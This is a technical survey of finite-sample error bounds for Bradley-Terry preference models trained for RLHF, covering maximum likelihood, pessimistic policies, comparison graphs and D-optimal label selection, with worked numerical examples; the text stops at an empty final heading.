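# Finite-sample error guarantees for preference models trained on actively chosen feedback

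## What is estimated, and what an error guarantee says

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers fit it to choices made by labellers, who read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the better one. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that steers a language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Developers can also use the predicted reward to pick the best of several sampled answers to a user's question.

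Labels take time and money to collect, especially where only an expert can judge, as in medicine. Researchers therefore want to know how fast a preference model's error falls as the number of labels n grows, and how much faster it falls under active selection, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons to label instead of drawing them at random. Statisticians have proved many error bounds, but these apply to different measures of error, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

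### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. One prompt was a question about who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. The prompt and its two answers make up one comparison, and the recorded choice is its label. A label carries at most one bit because it records which answer the participant preferred, but not by how much.

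People are also inconsistent. A labeller who sees the same pair twice may choose differently, and no fixed scoring of the answers can reproduce such choices, as Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, point out. The usual remedy is a model with chance built in. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard one in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. It gives every answer a reward r, a number nobody observes, and sets

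P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The function σ is the sigmoid. The logit of a preference is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit equals the reward difference between the two answers. At a logit of 0, both answers are equally likely to win. The first answer wins 73% of the time at a logit of 1, 92% at 2.4, and 99.3% at 5.

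### Linear rewards and how to fit them

Most of the theorems take the reward to be linear, r = θᵀφ, where φ is a vector of d features describing a prompt and an answer together, and θ is a vector of d weights. In a language model, the features come from the network itself. Commonly, a small linear layer turns the network's final hidden state into one score (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Liu and colleagues list the width of that state as 768 for GPT-2 small, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A realistic d therefore runs into the thousands.

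Developers usually train the whole network, including the last layer, but the theorems mostly assume fixed features and estimate only θ. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in a footnote that the features of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, could still change during reward training. They hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple.

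With frozen features a comparison shrinks to one vector, the feature difference z = φ₁ − φ₂, and its logit is zᵀθ. Write θ⋆ for the true parameter, the one that generates the labels, and θ̂ for the estimate. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ under which the observed labels are most probable. Equivalently, it minimises

Σ ln(1 + exp(−sᵢ zᵢᵀθ)),

with sᵢ = +1 where the labeller chose the first answer and −1 where the labeller chose the second. A label that agrees with a predicted logit of 1 adds 0.31 to this sum, and a label that contradicts it adds 1.31.

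This is logistic regression on feature differences, a view that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits to Böckenholt in 1988. It has no intercept because the order of the two answers should not matter. Swapping them flips the signs of both z and s, which leaves the sum unchanged. The sum is convex, so standard software finds its minimum whenever one exists.

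### Only reward differences can be learned

Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no preference probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that the likelihood is invariant to any reward shift that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot determine whether one prompt's answers are better overall than another's.

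In the linear model, the same fact means that labels cannot determine some weights. Zhu and colleagues give a two-feature example with one prompt, where the two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the first feature cancels and no number of labels can determine its weight. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adopting the convention that the entries of θ sum to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest either a similar normalisation or interpreting the fitted model only through the comparisons it implies.

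Which items are compared also matters. For a fixed list of items without features, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected. If no item in one group is ever compared with an item in another, the labels don't determine the gap between the groups. Features relax this condition because each comparison also gives information about every other comparison that shares its features.

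Finally, the labels don't determine the scale of the rewards. Li and Xu note that multiplying all rewards and the labeller's noise by the same factor gives identical choice probabilities, so researchers usually fix the noise scale at 1. A reward of 2 therefore has no absolute meaning, and doubling θ⋆ can reflect either stronger preferences or a less noisy labeller.

### Four kinds of error

Parameter error, the distance between θ̂ and θ⋆, is the classical target, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose that two features are an answer's length in words and its length in characters. Because these rise and fall together, the labels determine their combined effect but provide little information about each feature's share. As a result, θ̂ can be far from θ⋆ and still give nearly the same predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore weight the distance by the feature differences in the data, which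 discounts directions in which the comparisons hardly varied.

The logit error, |zᵀ(θ̂ − θ⋆)|, is the absolute error in the predicted log-odds of one comparison. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li et al., 2025) uses this measure. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a logit error of 0.4 changes the predicted probability by at most 0.1.

Ordering error depends only on whether zᵀθ̂ has the right sign. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) aims for a strict guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all pairs in the pool are ordered correctly. This requires that no pair is an exact tie, which the paper assumes. The same distinction applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*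 (2026) treats the accuracy of the ordering separately from how closely the model's scores approximate the true log-odds.

Policy error, or the sub-optimality gap, is the true reward of the best available answer minus the true reward of the answer that the fitted model ranks highest. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das et al., 2025) bounds this gap for its active method.

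These measures can differ even for a single prompt with three answers. Let the true rewards be 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C.

| Fitted rewards (A, B, C) | Largest logit error | Pairs in the wrong order | Reward lost by taking the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 2.0, 1.8 | 1.1 | none | 0 |
| 2.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.2 | B and C | 0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.1 | A and B | 1.0 |

Doubling every reward produces the same logit error as ranking B first, but doubling leaves the sub-optimality gap at zero, while ranking B first gives a gap of one. Confusing B with C also leaves the gap at zero. Zhao and Jun consider this a defect of the measure, since a reward model ought to grade all the answers, and a model with zero gap may still fail to distinguish the second-best answer from the third-best.

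A bound on logit error also gives guarantees about ordering and policy. If every logit is within ε of the truth, the model correctly orders every pair whose true rewards differ by more than ε. The true reward of its top-ranked answer is also at most ε below that of the best answer, because the top-ranked answer's fitted advantage over the best answer is at least zero, so its true advantage is at least −ε. Correct ordering or a good policy does not guarantee accurate logits, as the table shows.

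It is difficult to guarantee a small error on every comparison, because labels cover some comparisons well and others hardly at all. Yet optimising a policy means searching all the answers for the highest score, including the poorly covered ones. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers and linear rewards in which the answer picked by maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expectation at every n above 1, even as the weighted parameter error shrinks. Lowering the scores of poorly covered answers before choosing one fixes this. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates.

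### Information and leverage

How much one label contributes depends on the comparison. For a comparison with feature difference z, the Fisher information is

σ′(zᵀθ) z zᵀ, where σ′(s) = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

Summing this over all labelled comparisons gives the Fisher information matrix H, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, and so how precisely the labels determine θ in each direction. By the Cramér-Rao bound (presented in the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*), no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the inverse of the information. The factor σ′ is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.197 at a logit of 1 and 0.0066 at a logit of 5, where the labeller's answer is almost certain.

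The leverage of a comparison is zᵀH⁻¹z. In large samples, its square root is the standard error of that comparison's estimated logit. Suppose there are two features and 100 labels, all on nearly even choices. Ninety of the comparisons differ by one unit in the first feature only, and ten differ by one unit in the second only. H is then diagonal with entries 22.5 and 2.5. A new one-unit comparison along the first feature has leverage 0.044 and standard error 0.21, and one along the second has leverage 0.4 and standard error 0.63. Fifty labels on each would bring both leverages to 0.08. Active selection is meant to reduce this kind of imbalance. D-optimal design, for instance, chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of H.

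### A model with one parameter

Suppose d = 1, θ⋆ = 1, and every comparison has z = 1. The first answer wins with probability 0.731, and each label carries information 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. After n labels the standard error is 1/√(0.197n), about 0.23 at 100 labels and 0.11 at 400.

The estimate here has a closed form, θ̂ = ln(k/(n − k)), where k of the n labels favour the first answer. With n = 100, θ̂ is 0.75 for k = 68, 0.99 for k = 73 and 1.27 for k = 78. This is about the spread that a standard error of 0.23 implies.

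If the analyst can choose z, the information per label becomes z²σ′(z). A larger z magnifies the influence of θ on the outcome, but it also makes the choice closer to certain. Information peaks near z = 2.4, at about 0.44 per label, and falls to 0.17 by z = 5. At the peak, the standard error is 0.15 after 100 labels and 0.075 after 400. About 180 labels at this z give the same standard error as 400 at z = 1.

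That saves more than half the labels, but it improves only the constant factor. Under either choice of z, the error still falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

The saving also requires an analyst to guess the unknown parameter θ⋆ or learn it along the way, because the best z is 2.4/θ⋆. Zhao and Jun cap the length of z at 1, as is common in such analyses. Under that cap, the best question in this example is z = 1, and choosing gains nothing.

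### When every label agrees

With ten labels at z = 1, all ten favour the first answer with probability 0.731¹⁰, about 4%. When they do, the sum to minimise is 10 ln(1 + e^−θ), which keeps falling as θ grows, so the unconstrained estimate is infinite and the fitted model predicts an eleventh choice with certainty. At z = 2.4, the most informative setting by the large-sample calculation, all ten labels agree 42% of the time. The standard error does not reflect this risk.

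Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain that, once the inputs span all d dimensions, a finite MLE exists only if the data are not linearly separated. Data are separated when some non-zero θ contradicts none of the labels. Separation is more likely in higher dimensions, because there are more directions to try, and with a stronger signal, because fewer labels are surprising. If n is at most d and the feature differences are linearly independent, some θ always reproduces every label. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so the first 4,096 labels can never yield a finite unconstrained estimate if their feature differences are linearly independent. Li and Xu stress that the information matrix H can be positive definite even when the observed labels are separated. In the ten-label example, for instance, H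 equals 1.97.

Analysts respond by confining θ to a bounded set or adding a penalty. With the bound |θ| ≤ 2 and ten labels that all agree, the estimate is 2. With the same labels and a ridge penalty of λθ²/2, it is 1.63 for λ = 1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.1. Li and Xu object that along a separated direction the size of the estimate depends mainly on the strength of the regulariser, which the analyst chooses. They also discuss Bayesian priors and Firth's correction, an adjustment to the likelihood that reduces small-sample bias, and note that the correction generally makes the fitting problem non-convex. A bounded set keeps the problem convex, but the analyst has to choose its size before seeing the data.

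### Reading a guarantee

A finite-sample guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", where ε is a formula in n, d and δ. The probability is over the random labels. If we repeatedly collected fresh labels for the same comparisons and refitted the model, then with δ = 0.05 the error would exceed ε in at most 5% of the repetitions. We can't tell from the formula whether a particular dataset is one of these.

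The failure probability δ must cover unlucky runs, such as those in which all labels agree and the unconstrained estimate is infinite. With ten labels at z = 1, no finite bound on that estimate can hold with probability above about 96%. Its expected squared error is infinite at every n, because unanimous labels always have some chance of occurring. A high-probability guarantee avoids this problem by excluding the rare runs, while a bound on θ makes the expected squared error finite.

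An asymptotic statement, by contrast, describes the limit as n goes to infinity. In the example, √n(θ̂ − θ⋆) approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/0.197, and the standard errors of 0.23 and 0.11 rely on that limit. Chardon and colleagues object that such a result does not specify how large n must be before it applies. They give the example of a requirement that n be much larger than e^B, where B measures the strength of the signal. For any fixed B, this requirement is always met in the limit, so it does not appear in asymptotic theory, even if meeting it in practice would take a very large number of labels.

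A finite-sample guarantee can require many more labels than an asymptotic interval of the same width. Zhao and Jun use a confidence interval, due to Jun and colleagues in 2021, for comparisons fixed without looking at the labels. It bounds the logit error by 2.4 × √leverage × √(ln(2(2 + m)/δ)), where m is the number of distinct comparisons. It applies only once the largest leverage among the labelled comparisons is below 1/(64(d ln 6 + ln((2 + m)/δ))). In the one-parameter example with δ = 0.05, meeting that condition takes about 1,900 labels, and the guaranteed error is then 0.27. The asymptotic 95% interval is ±0.10 with the same number of labels, and it reaches ±0.27 with about 270.

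Most of that sevenfold gap comes from slack in the proof. The guarantee is still informative because 0.27 is small compared with a true logit of 1. A bound is vacuous if it is at least as large as the largest possible error. For example, if θ⋆ and θ̂ must both lie between −1 and 1, they can't be more than 2 apart, so a bound of 2 on their distance adds no information.

### Three standing assumptions

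Nearly all the theory for linear rewards rests on three assumptions. The first is that the reward is linear in features known in advance, which makes the fitting problem convex and lets one d-by-d matrix describe what the labels have determined about the parameters. The second is that the model is well specified, meaning that some permitted θ⋆ generates the labels, so there is a true parameter to estimate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists many proofs that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters under this assumption. The third is that features and parameters are bounded, which keeps the estimate finite and the curvature constant, the smallest value of σ′ over the allowed logits, above zero. Many of the bounds divide by this constant, which is 0.197 if logits stay within 1 of zero and 0.0066 if they may reach 5.

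## Maximum likelihood on a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often fit a preference model to a dataset that already exists, with every comparison chosen and labelled before training starts. The standard error bound for this case is a lemma of Zhu and colleagues. It assumes linear rewards, feature vectors φ of length at most L, and a parameter θ of length at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

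‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(S+λI) ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here S is the average of z zᵀ over the labelled comparisons, ‖v‖_M stands for √(vᵀMv), C is an unspecified constant, γ is the curvature constant, and λ is any positive number. With λ close to zero, the left side is the root-mean-square logit error over the labelled comparisons.

The paper gives two versions of γ. The lemma as printed uses σ′(LB), while its proof and the later Theorem 4.2 use σ′(2LB). The second version is correct because two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so logits can reach 2LB. From here on, γ means σ′(2LB). If the largest logit is 5, the printed formula gives γ = 0.070 instead of 0.0066 and understates the number of labels by a factor of about 110.

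### The proof

Let ℓ(θ) be the average of ln(1 + exp(−s zᵀθ)) over the n labels, let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, and let g be the gradient of ℓ at θ⋆. The estimate θ̂ minimises ℓ over the permitted parameters. These include θ⋆ because the model is well specified, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆).

The next step shows that ℓ curves upwards around θ⋆. Its matrix of second derivatives is the average of σ′(zᵀθ) z zᵀ. Because features and parameters are bounded, every factor σ′ is at least γ, so the matrix is at least γS in every direction. Taylor's theorem then gives

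ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + gᵀΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_S.

This step uses the linearity of the reward, since a nonlinear reward would add a term for its own curvature, which can be negative. Combining the two inequalities gives (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_S ≤ −gᵀΔ, so the gradient g of the loss at θ⋆ limits how far the estimate can be from θ⋆.

That slope comes entirely from noise in the labels. It equals minus the average of e·z, where e is 1 or 0 (first answer chosen or not) minus the true probability σ(zᵀθ⋆). Each e has mean zero because the model is well specified, and the e's are independent because nobody used the labels to choose the comparisons. The n noise terms form a vector in n dimensions, but only its projection onto the d dimensions spanned by the features can move the fit. Each term has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of gᵀS⁻¹g is at most d/(4n). An inequality that Hsu, Kakade and Zhang published in 2012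 turns this into a high-probability statement:

gᵀS⁻¹g ≤ (d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / (4n).

Finally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds −gᵀΔ by √(gᵀS⁻¹g) · ‖Δ‖_S. Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_S gives

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_S ≤ (1/γ) √( (d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

S is invertible only if the comparisons span all d dimensions. If they don't, Zhu and colleagues replace S with S + λI throughout. Two permitted parameters are at most 2B apart, so this adds at most 2γλB² to the right side of the inequality for ‖Δ‖². This added term becomes the λB² in the lemma.

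### An explicit constant

Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, so nobody can compute an error from their lemma alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supply the constant. For linear rewards and λ = 0 their first theorem is the last formula above, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). (Their Taylor expansion drops the factor of 1/2, but they also assume noisier labels than necessary, and the two cancel.)

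In the earlier example with one parameter, θ⋆ = 1 and z = 1, the formula with δ = 0.05 gives an error of at most 16.4/√n, which is 0.38 at 1,900 labels. With the same number of labels, the interval that Zhao and Jun use gives 0.27, and the asymptotic interval gives ±0.10. The formula is looser than either, but it holds from the first label.

Chen and colleagues call their result tighter because Zhu and colleagues' bound does not go to zero while λ stays fixed. For linear rewards this advantage is slight, since Zhu and colleagues recommend a λ that shrinks as 1/n. The real gain there is the constant. (For nonlinear rewards the difference is larger, because the older bound never reaches zero.)

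Their second theorem replaces the unknown θ⋆ with the fitted θ̂ in the matrix that measures distance, so that an analyst can compute the bound from the data. With linear rewards, S does not depend on θ, so the first bound can already be computed. The second bound is then much looser, because it also divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of S. If every z has length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 1/d. With L = 1/2, 4,096 features (the width of LLaMA 7B) and δ = 0.05, the second bound is at least 300 times the first. Both theorems use the worst-case γ, even if the fitted logits are all moderate.

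### The price of large logits

Since γ enters the bound squared, the required number of labels grows as 1/γ². Raising the largest allowed logit from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies that number by roughly 870. The table applies the explicit formula to 4,096 features with δ = 0.05. The target is a root-mean-square logit error of 0.4, which means an error of at most 0.1 in predicted probability.

| Largest logit | γ | Labels until the bound stops being vacuous | Labels to guarantee 0.4 | Labels for 0.4 in large-sample theory, worst case |
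|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 28,000 | 700,000 | 130,000 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 240,000 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 59,000 | 13 million | 570,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 980,000 | 610 million | 3.9 million |

The last column uses the asymptotic covariance, which is the inverse of the Fisher information, and assumes that every comparison has the largest logit. Even then, the number of labels grows only as 1/γ, by a factor of 30 instead of 870. The extra factor of 1/γ in the proof comes from its bound on the label noise. At a logit of 5 the noise has variance 0.0066, but the proof bounds it by 1/4, the variance when both options are equally likely.

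The bound is loose for a second reason: γ describes the most lopsided comparison possible within the bounds, while a real dataset also contains closer calls. Chardon and colleagues review how much these closer calls improve the guarantee when the features are random. They measure error by the excess log loss, which is the fitted model's log loss on new labels minus the true model's. For sub-Gaussian features, a broad class, the best general bound is e^(cB) d/n for some constant c, and some exponential dependence on the signal strength B is unavoidable. For Gaussian features, Ostrovskii and Bach had already reduced the exponential factor to B³, provided that n exceeds a multiple of B⁸d up to logarithms, and Chardon and colleagues lower both exponents.

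Gaussian features always produce some close comparisons. If the logits have a standard deviation of 5, about 16% of them still lie within 1 of zero, and these comparisons give the log-likelihood the curvature that lopsided ones don't. Whether a real preference dataset behaves like this depends on how its answers were paired. Pairs of answers from two models of similar quality should include many close comparisons, but pairs from a strong model and a much weaker one may include few.

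### What the weighted norm leaves out

A small root-mean-square error over the dataset does not guarantee a small error on any particular comparison. At a root mean square of 0.4, at most a quarter of the labelled comparisons can have a logit error above 0.8, but the bound does not identify them. For a single comparison z, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|zᵀΔ| ≤ ‖z‖_(S⁻¹) · ‖Δ‖_S.

The first factor measures how poorly the data cover z. Its square averages exactly d over the labelled comparisons, so a typical value with 4,096 features is 64. The 700,000 labels in the first row of the table then guarantee a logit error of at most 26 on a typical comparison, which is vacuous when no logit exceeds 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.4 this way requires 4,096 times as many labels, about 2.9 billion. The interval that Zhao and Jun use avoids the factor of 64 because it treats one comparison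 at a time, but the minimum sample size at which it applies grows as d².

The error is even less constrained in directions that no comparison covered. If Sv = 0, then adding any multiple of v to θ̂ leaves ‖Δ‖_S unchanged. Replacing S with S + λI gives every direction some weight, but along an uncovered direction the lemma then bounds the error only by C√(B² + a positive term). An analyst who has confined θ to a ball of radius B already has about as tight a bound before seeing any data.

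### A greedy policy that fails at every sample size

These gaps matter once someone uses the fitted rewards to choose answers. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four answers and true parameter θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ |

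All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and these are informative only about θ₂. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about θ₁. The labeller picks a₂, the worse answer, with probability 0.27. When this happens, the MLE makes θ̂₁ positive and as large as the constraints and the other labels allow. Because θ̂₁ is positive, a₁ outscores a₄ and a₂ outscores a₃, so a policy that takes the highest fitted reward picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.0.

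More labels don't help, because they all go to the other pair. The published proof covers n above 500, where it gives an expected loss of 0.13. For smaller n, the proof fails only if a₁ beats a₂ almost every time, which is rare enough that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n above 1. The problem barely shows in the weighted error ‖Δ‖_S. At n = 1,000, θ̂₁ can be about 2.4 too high, but this contributes only 0.075 to ‖Δ‖_S because only one comparison in a thousand depends on that parameter.

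### Pessimism

The remedy is to score each answer by the lowest reward that the data still allow. Let f be the right-hand side of the lemma. With probability at least 1 − δ, θ⋆ lies within distance f of θ̂, and for a single prompt the lowest reward over that region is

θ̂ᵀ(φ − v) − f · ‖φ − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹).

The vector v is a reference point, such as the features of a common answer. Subtracting it does not change any ranking, but it can greatly shrink the penalty, because labels determine the differences between answers' scores better than they determine the scores themselves.

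With v = 0 in the example, the penalties on a₁ and a₂ do not shrink as n grows, because only one comparison covers their first feature. The penalty on a₄ shrinks as 1/√n, and a₃ has no penalty. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses a₃, at a loss of 0.1, until the penalty on a₄ falls below θ̂₂, and then switches to a₄. By the explicit formula with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.105 (no labelled comparison here can have a logit above 2), it switches at around 120,000 labels.

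Zhu and colleagues prove in general that the pessimistic policy loses at most a constant times f · ‖φ⋆ − v‖_((S+λI)⁻¹), where φ⋆ is the average feature vector of the best answers. While θ⋆ stays inside the region, a pessimistic score never exceeds the true reward, so a poorly covered answer cannot be chosen because its reward was overestimated by chance. The best answer's score falls short of its true reward by at most twice its penalty, and the chosen answer scores at least as high. The data therefore need to cover the best answers but not all the others. The same guarantee holds against any other policy the data cover, so even if the best answers are missing from the data, the method's loss is bounded relative to the best policy the data do cover.

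No method can guarantee a much smaller loss. Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage factor of the best policy. For d above 6, Λ at least 2 and n at least a multiple of dΛ², Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). They use d/3 prompts with three answers each. For each prompt, one answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-covered rival, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve that answer. These comparisons are too few to reveal a gap smaller than about Λ√(d/n). The upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, but the construction keeps B at 1, so it does not show that the 1/γ in the upper bound is necessary.

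Pessimism can't replace missing data, so it doesn't guarantee a small loss on every dataset. Chen and colleagues give an example with four answers in which a third feature appears only in the best answer, and no labelled comparison involves that answer. The pessimistic policy never chooses it and loses at least 1.0 for every n. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is vacuous in this case.

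For neural networks, the lowest reward over the region is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues view the penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT as a substitute. This penalty keeps the trained policy close to the original model, and so near answers that the data cover. They offer their analysis as a rationale for the penalty but do not prove that it achieves the pessimistic rate.

### When every item has its own score

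Coverage is easiest to see in the tabular case, where each of the d items has its own score and there are no shared features. Each z has a +1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. S becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records what share of the labels each pair received. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues analysed this case in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), and Zhu and colleagues extended their argument to general features.

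Shah and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the MLE in the weighted norm is of order d/n for any connected graph, and that no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. In the Euclidean norm, which counts every score equally, the upper bound becomes d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of S. (The smallest is always zero, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.) The eigenvalues of S sum to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1) and the best possible rate is d²/n.

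The table shows how much the layout of the comparisons matters. The last column gives the values that large-sample theory predicts for 100 evenly matched items, with 10,000 labels spread equally over the pairs in the graph.

| Graph | Squared Euclidean error (Shah and colleagues) | Standard error of the least certain gap between two items |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair | d²/n | 0.20 |
| Star: one item against each of the others | d²/n | 0.28 |
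| Barbell: two complete halves joined by one pair | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 1.0 |
| Path: each item against the next | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 2.0 |

On a path, the estimated gap between the first and last items is the sum of 99 estimated steps, so their errors accumulate. In the barbell, only about four of the 10,000 labels fall on the pair that joins the halves, and the estimate of how one half compares with the other depends on those four. The star has 99 distinct pairs and the complete graph has 4,950, but the star does nearly as well because any two items are at most two steps apart.

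If we treat each compared pair as a resistor in an electrical network, with a resistance that falls as the pair receives more labels, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is the resistance between them. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a finite-sample version, in which the relative error of their algorithm scales with the square root of the graph's resistance once each pair has enough labels. They also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

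Shah and colleagues also ran simulations with normally distributed noise instead of logistic noise. The complete graph and the star had the smallest errors, and the path and the barbell had the largest. The constant in front of d²/n lay between 0 and 9, so in the tabular case d²/n is a usable estimate of the error. They also found that the error depends on d and n in the same way whether people give numerical scores or comparisons, and that using comparisons increases the error only by a constant factor.

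These results suit a fixed list of items, such as a set of language models ranked by users' votes. They don't carry over directly to a reward model's training data, where most prompts appear once with two new answers. The comparison graph then consists of isolated pairs, linked only through shared features.

### Rankings of more than two answers

Labellers sometimes rank K answers to a prompt at once. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, in which the labeller ranks each answer first with probability proportional to its e^r, then chooses among the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. With two answers it reduces to Bradley-Terry. An analyst can maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit those as if they were separate comparisons.

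Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both estimators, with n now counting rankings. Their bound for the split version has the same form as for pairs. Their bound for the full likelihood is weaker, with an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root and a smaller curvature constant. For K = 4, that factor alone means 256 times as many rankings are needed for the same guarantee. However, the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the K⁴ to a loose proof, so comparing the bounds does not show which estimator to use. For labellers who name only the best of m items, Shah and colleagues find that m changes the constants but not the dependence on d and n.

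## Choosing all the comparisons before any label arrives

An analyst with a large pool of unlabelled comparisons can avoid the gaps in coverage that an existing dataset may have by choosing which comparisons to label. In a fixed design, the analyst makes this choice from the feature differences alone, before seeing any label, so the whole set can go to labellers at once. Because no label influences the choice, the bounds for existing datasets still apply.

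### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

A design π gives each comparison z in the pool a share π(z) of the n labels. Let V(π) = Σ π(z) z zᵀ. If we ignore curvature, the leverage of z after n labels is zᵀV(π)⁻¹z / n.

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V(π), which minimises the volume of the confidence region around θ̂. A G-optimal design minimises the largest leverage in the pool, which limits the error on the worst-predicted comparison. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, if the pool spans all d dimensions, the same designs are optimal under both criteria and their largest leverage is exactly d/n.

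The proof uses the average of zᵀV⁻¹z under the design, which is Σ π(z) zᵀV⁻¹z = trace(V⁻¹V) = d for any design, so the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z is at least d. The derivative of ln det V(π) with respect to π(z) is also zᵀV⁻¹z. Moving a small share of the labels to one comparison z, taken proportionally from the whole design, therefore changes ln det V at the rate zᵀV⁻¹z − d. At a maximum, no such move can increase ln det V, so zᵀV⁻¹z is at most d for every z in the pool, and the largest value is exactly d. Conversely, if no value exceeds d, none of these rates is positive, and because ln det V is concave, the design maximizes it.

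A randomly drawn dataset has the same average leverage, d/n, over its own comparisons, but a few of them can have very large leverage. A D-optimal design prevents this without lowering the average. With 4,096 features, logits of at most 1 and 700,000 labels, the earlier bound of 26 on the logit error of a typical comparison now holds for every comparison in the pool, but it is still vacuous because it is far larger than the logits themselves.

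### A pool with a rare direction

Suppose there are two features. In 99% of the comparisons in the pool, the two items differ by one unit in the first feature only. In the other 1%, they differ by one unit in the second only. All the comparisons have the same curvature, so the calculation can omit it. The determinant of V is p(1 − p), where p is the share of labels spent on the rarer comparisons, and it is largest at p = 1/2.

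| Design | Share of labels on the rare direction | Variance, common direction | Variance, rare direction | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1% | 1.01/n | 100/n | 2/n |
| D-optimal | 50% | 2/n | 2/n | 2/n |
| Lowest pool average | 9% | 1.1/n | 11/n | 1.2/n |

The D-optimal design cuts the variance on the rare direction by a factor of 50 and doubles it on the common one. If all the choices are nearly even, σ′ is 0.25 and each variance is four times the value in the table. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of a rare comparison's logit is then 0.63 under uniform sampling and 0.09 under the D-optimal design. Uniform sampling needs 50,000 labels to reach 0.09.

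However, D-optimal design is no more accurate here than uniform sampling when averaged over the pool. It suits an analyst who will later search all the answers for the highest score. An analyst who cares about average accuracy should put about 9% of the labels on the rare direction.

The fiftyfold gain also requires enough labels along the rare direction. In a pool of 10,000 comparisons, only 100 lie along it. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the D-optimal design puts 500 on those 100 comparisons, or five on each. If each comparison can be labelled only once, the rare direction gets at most 100 labels, and the gain over uniform sampling is tenfold. Repeated labels help only if their noise is independent, as it is when five people answer separately but not when one person remembers an earlier answer.

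### Designs over lists of answers

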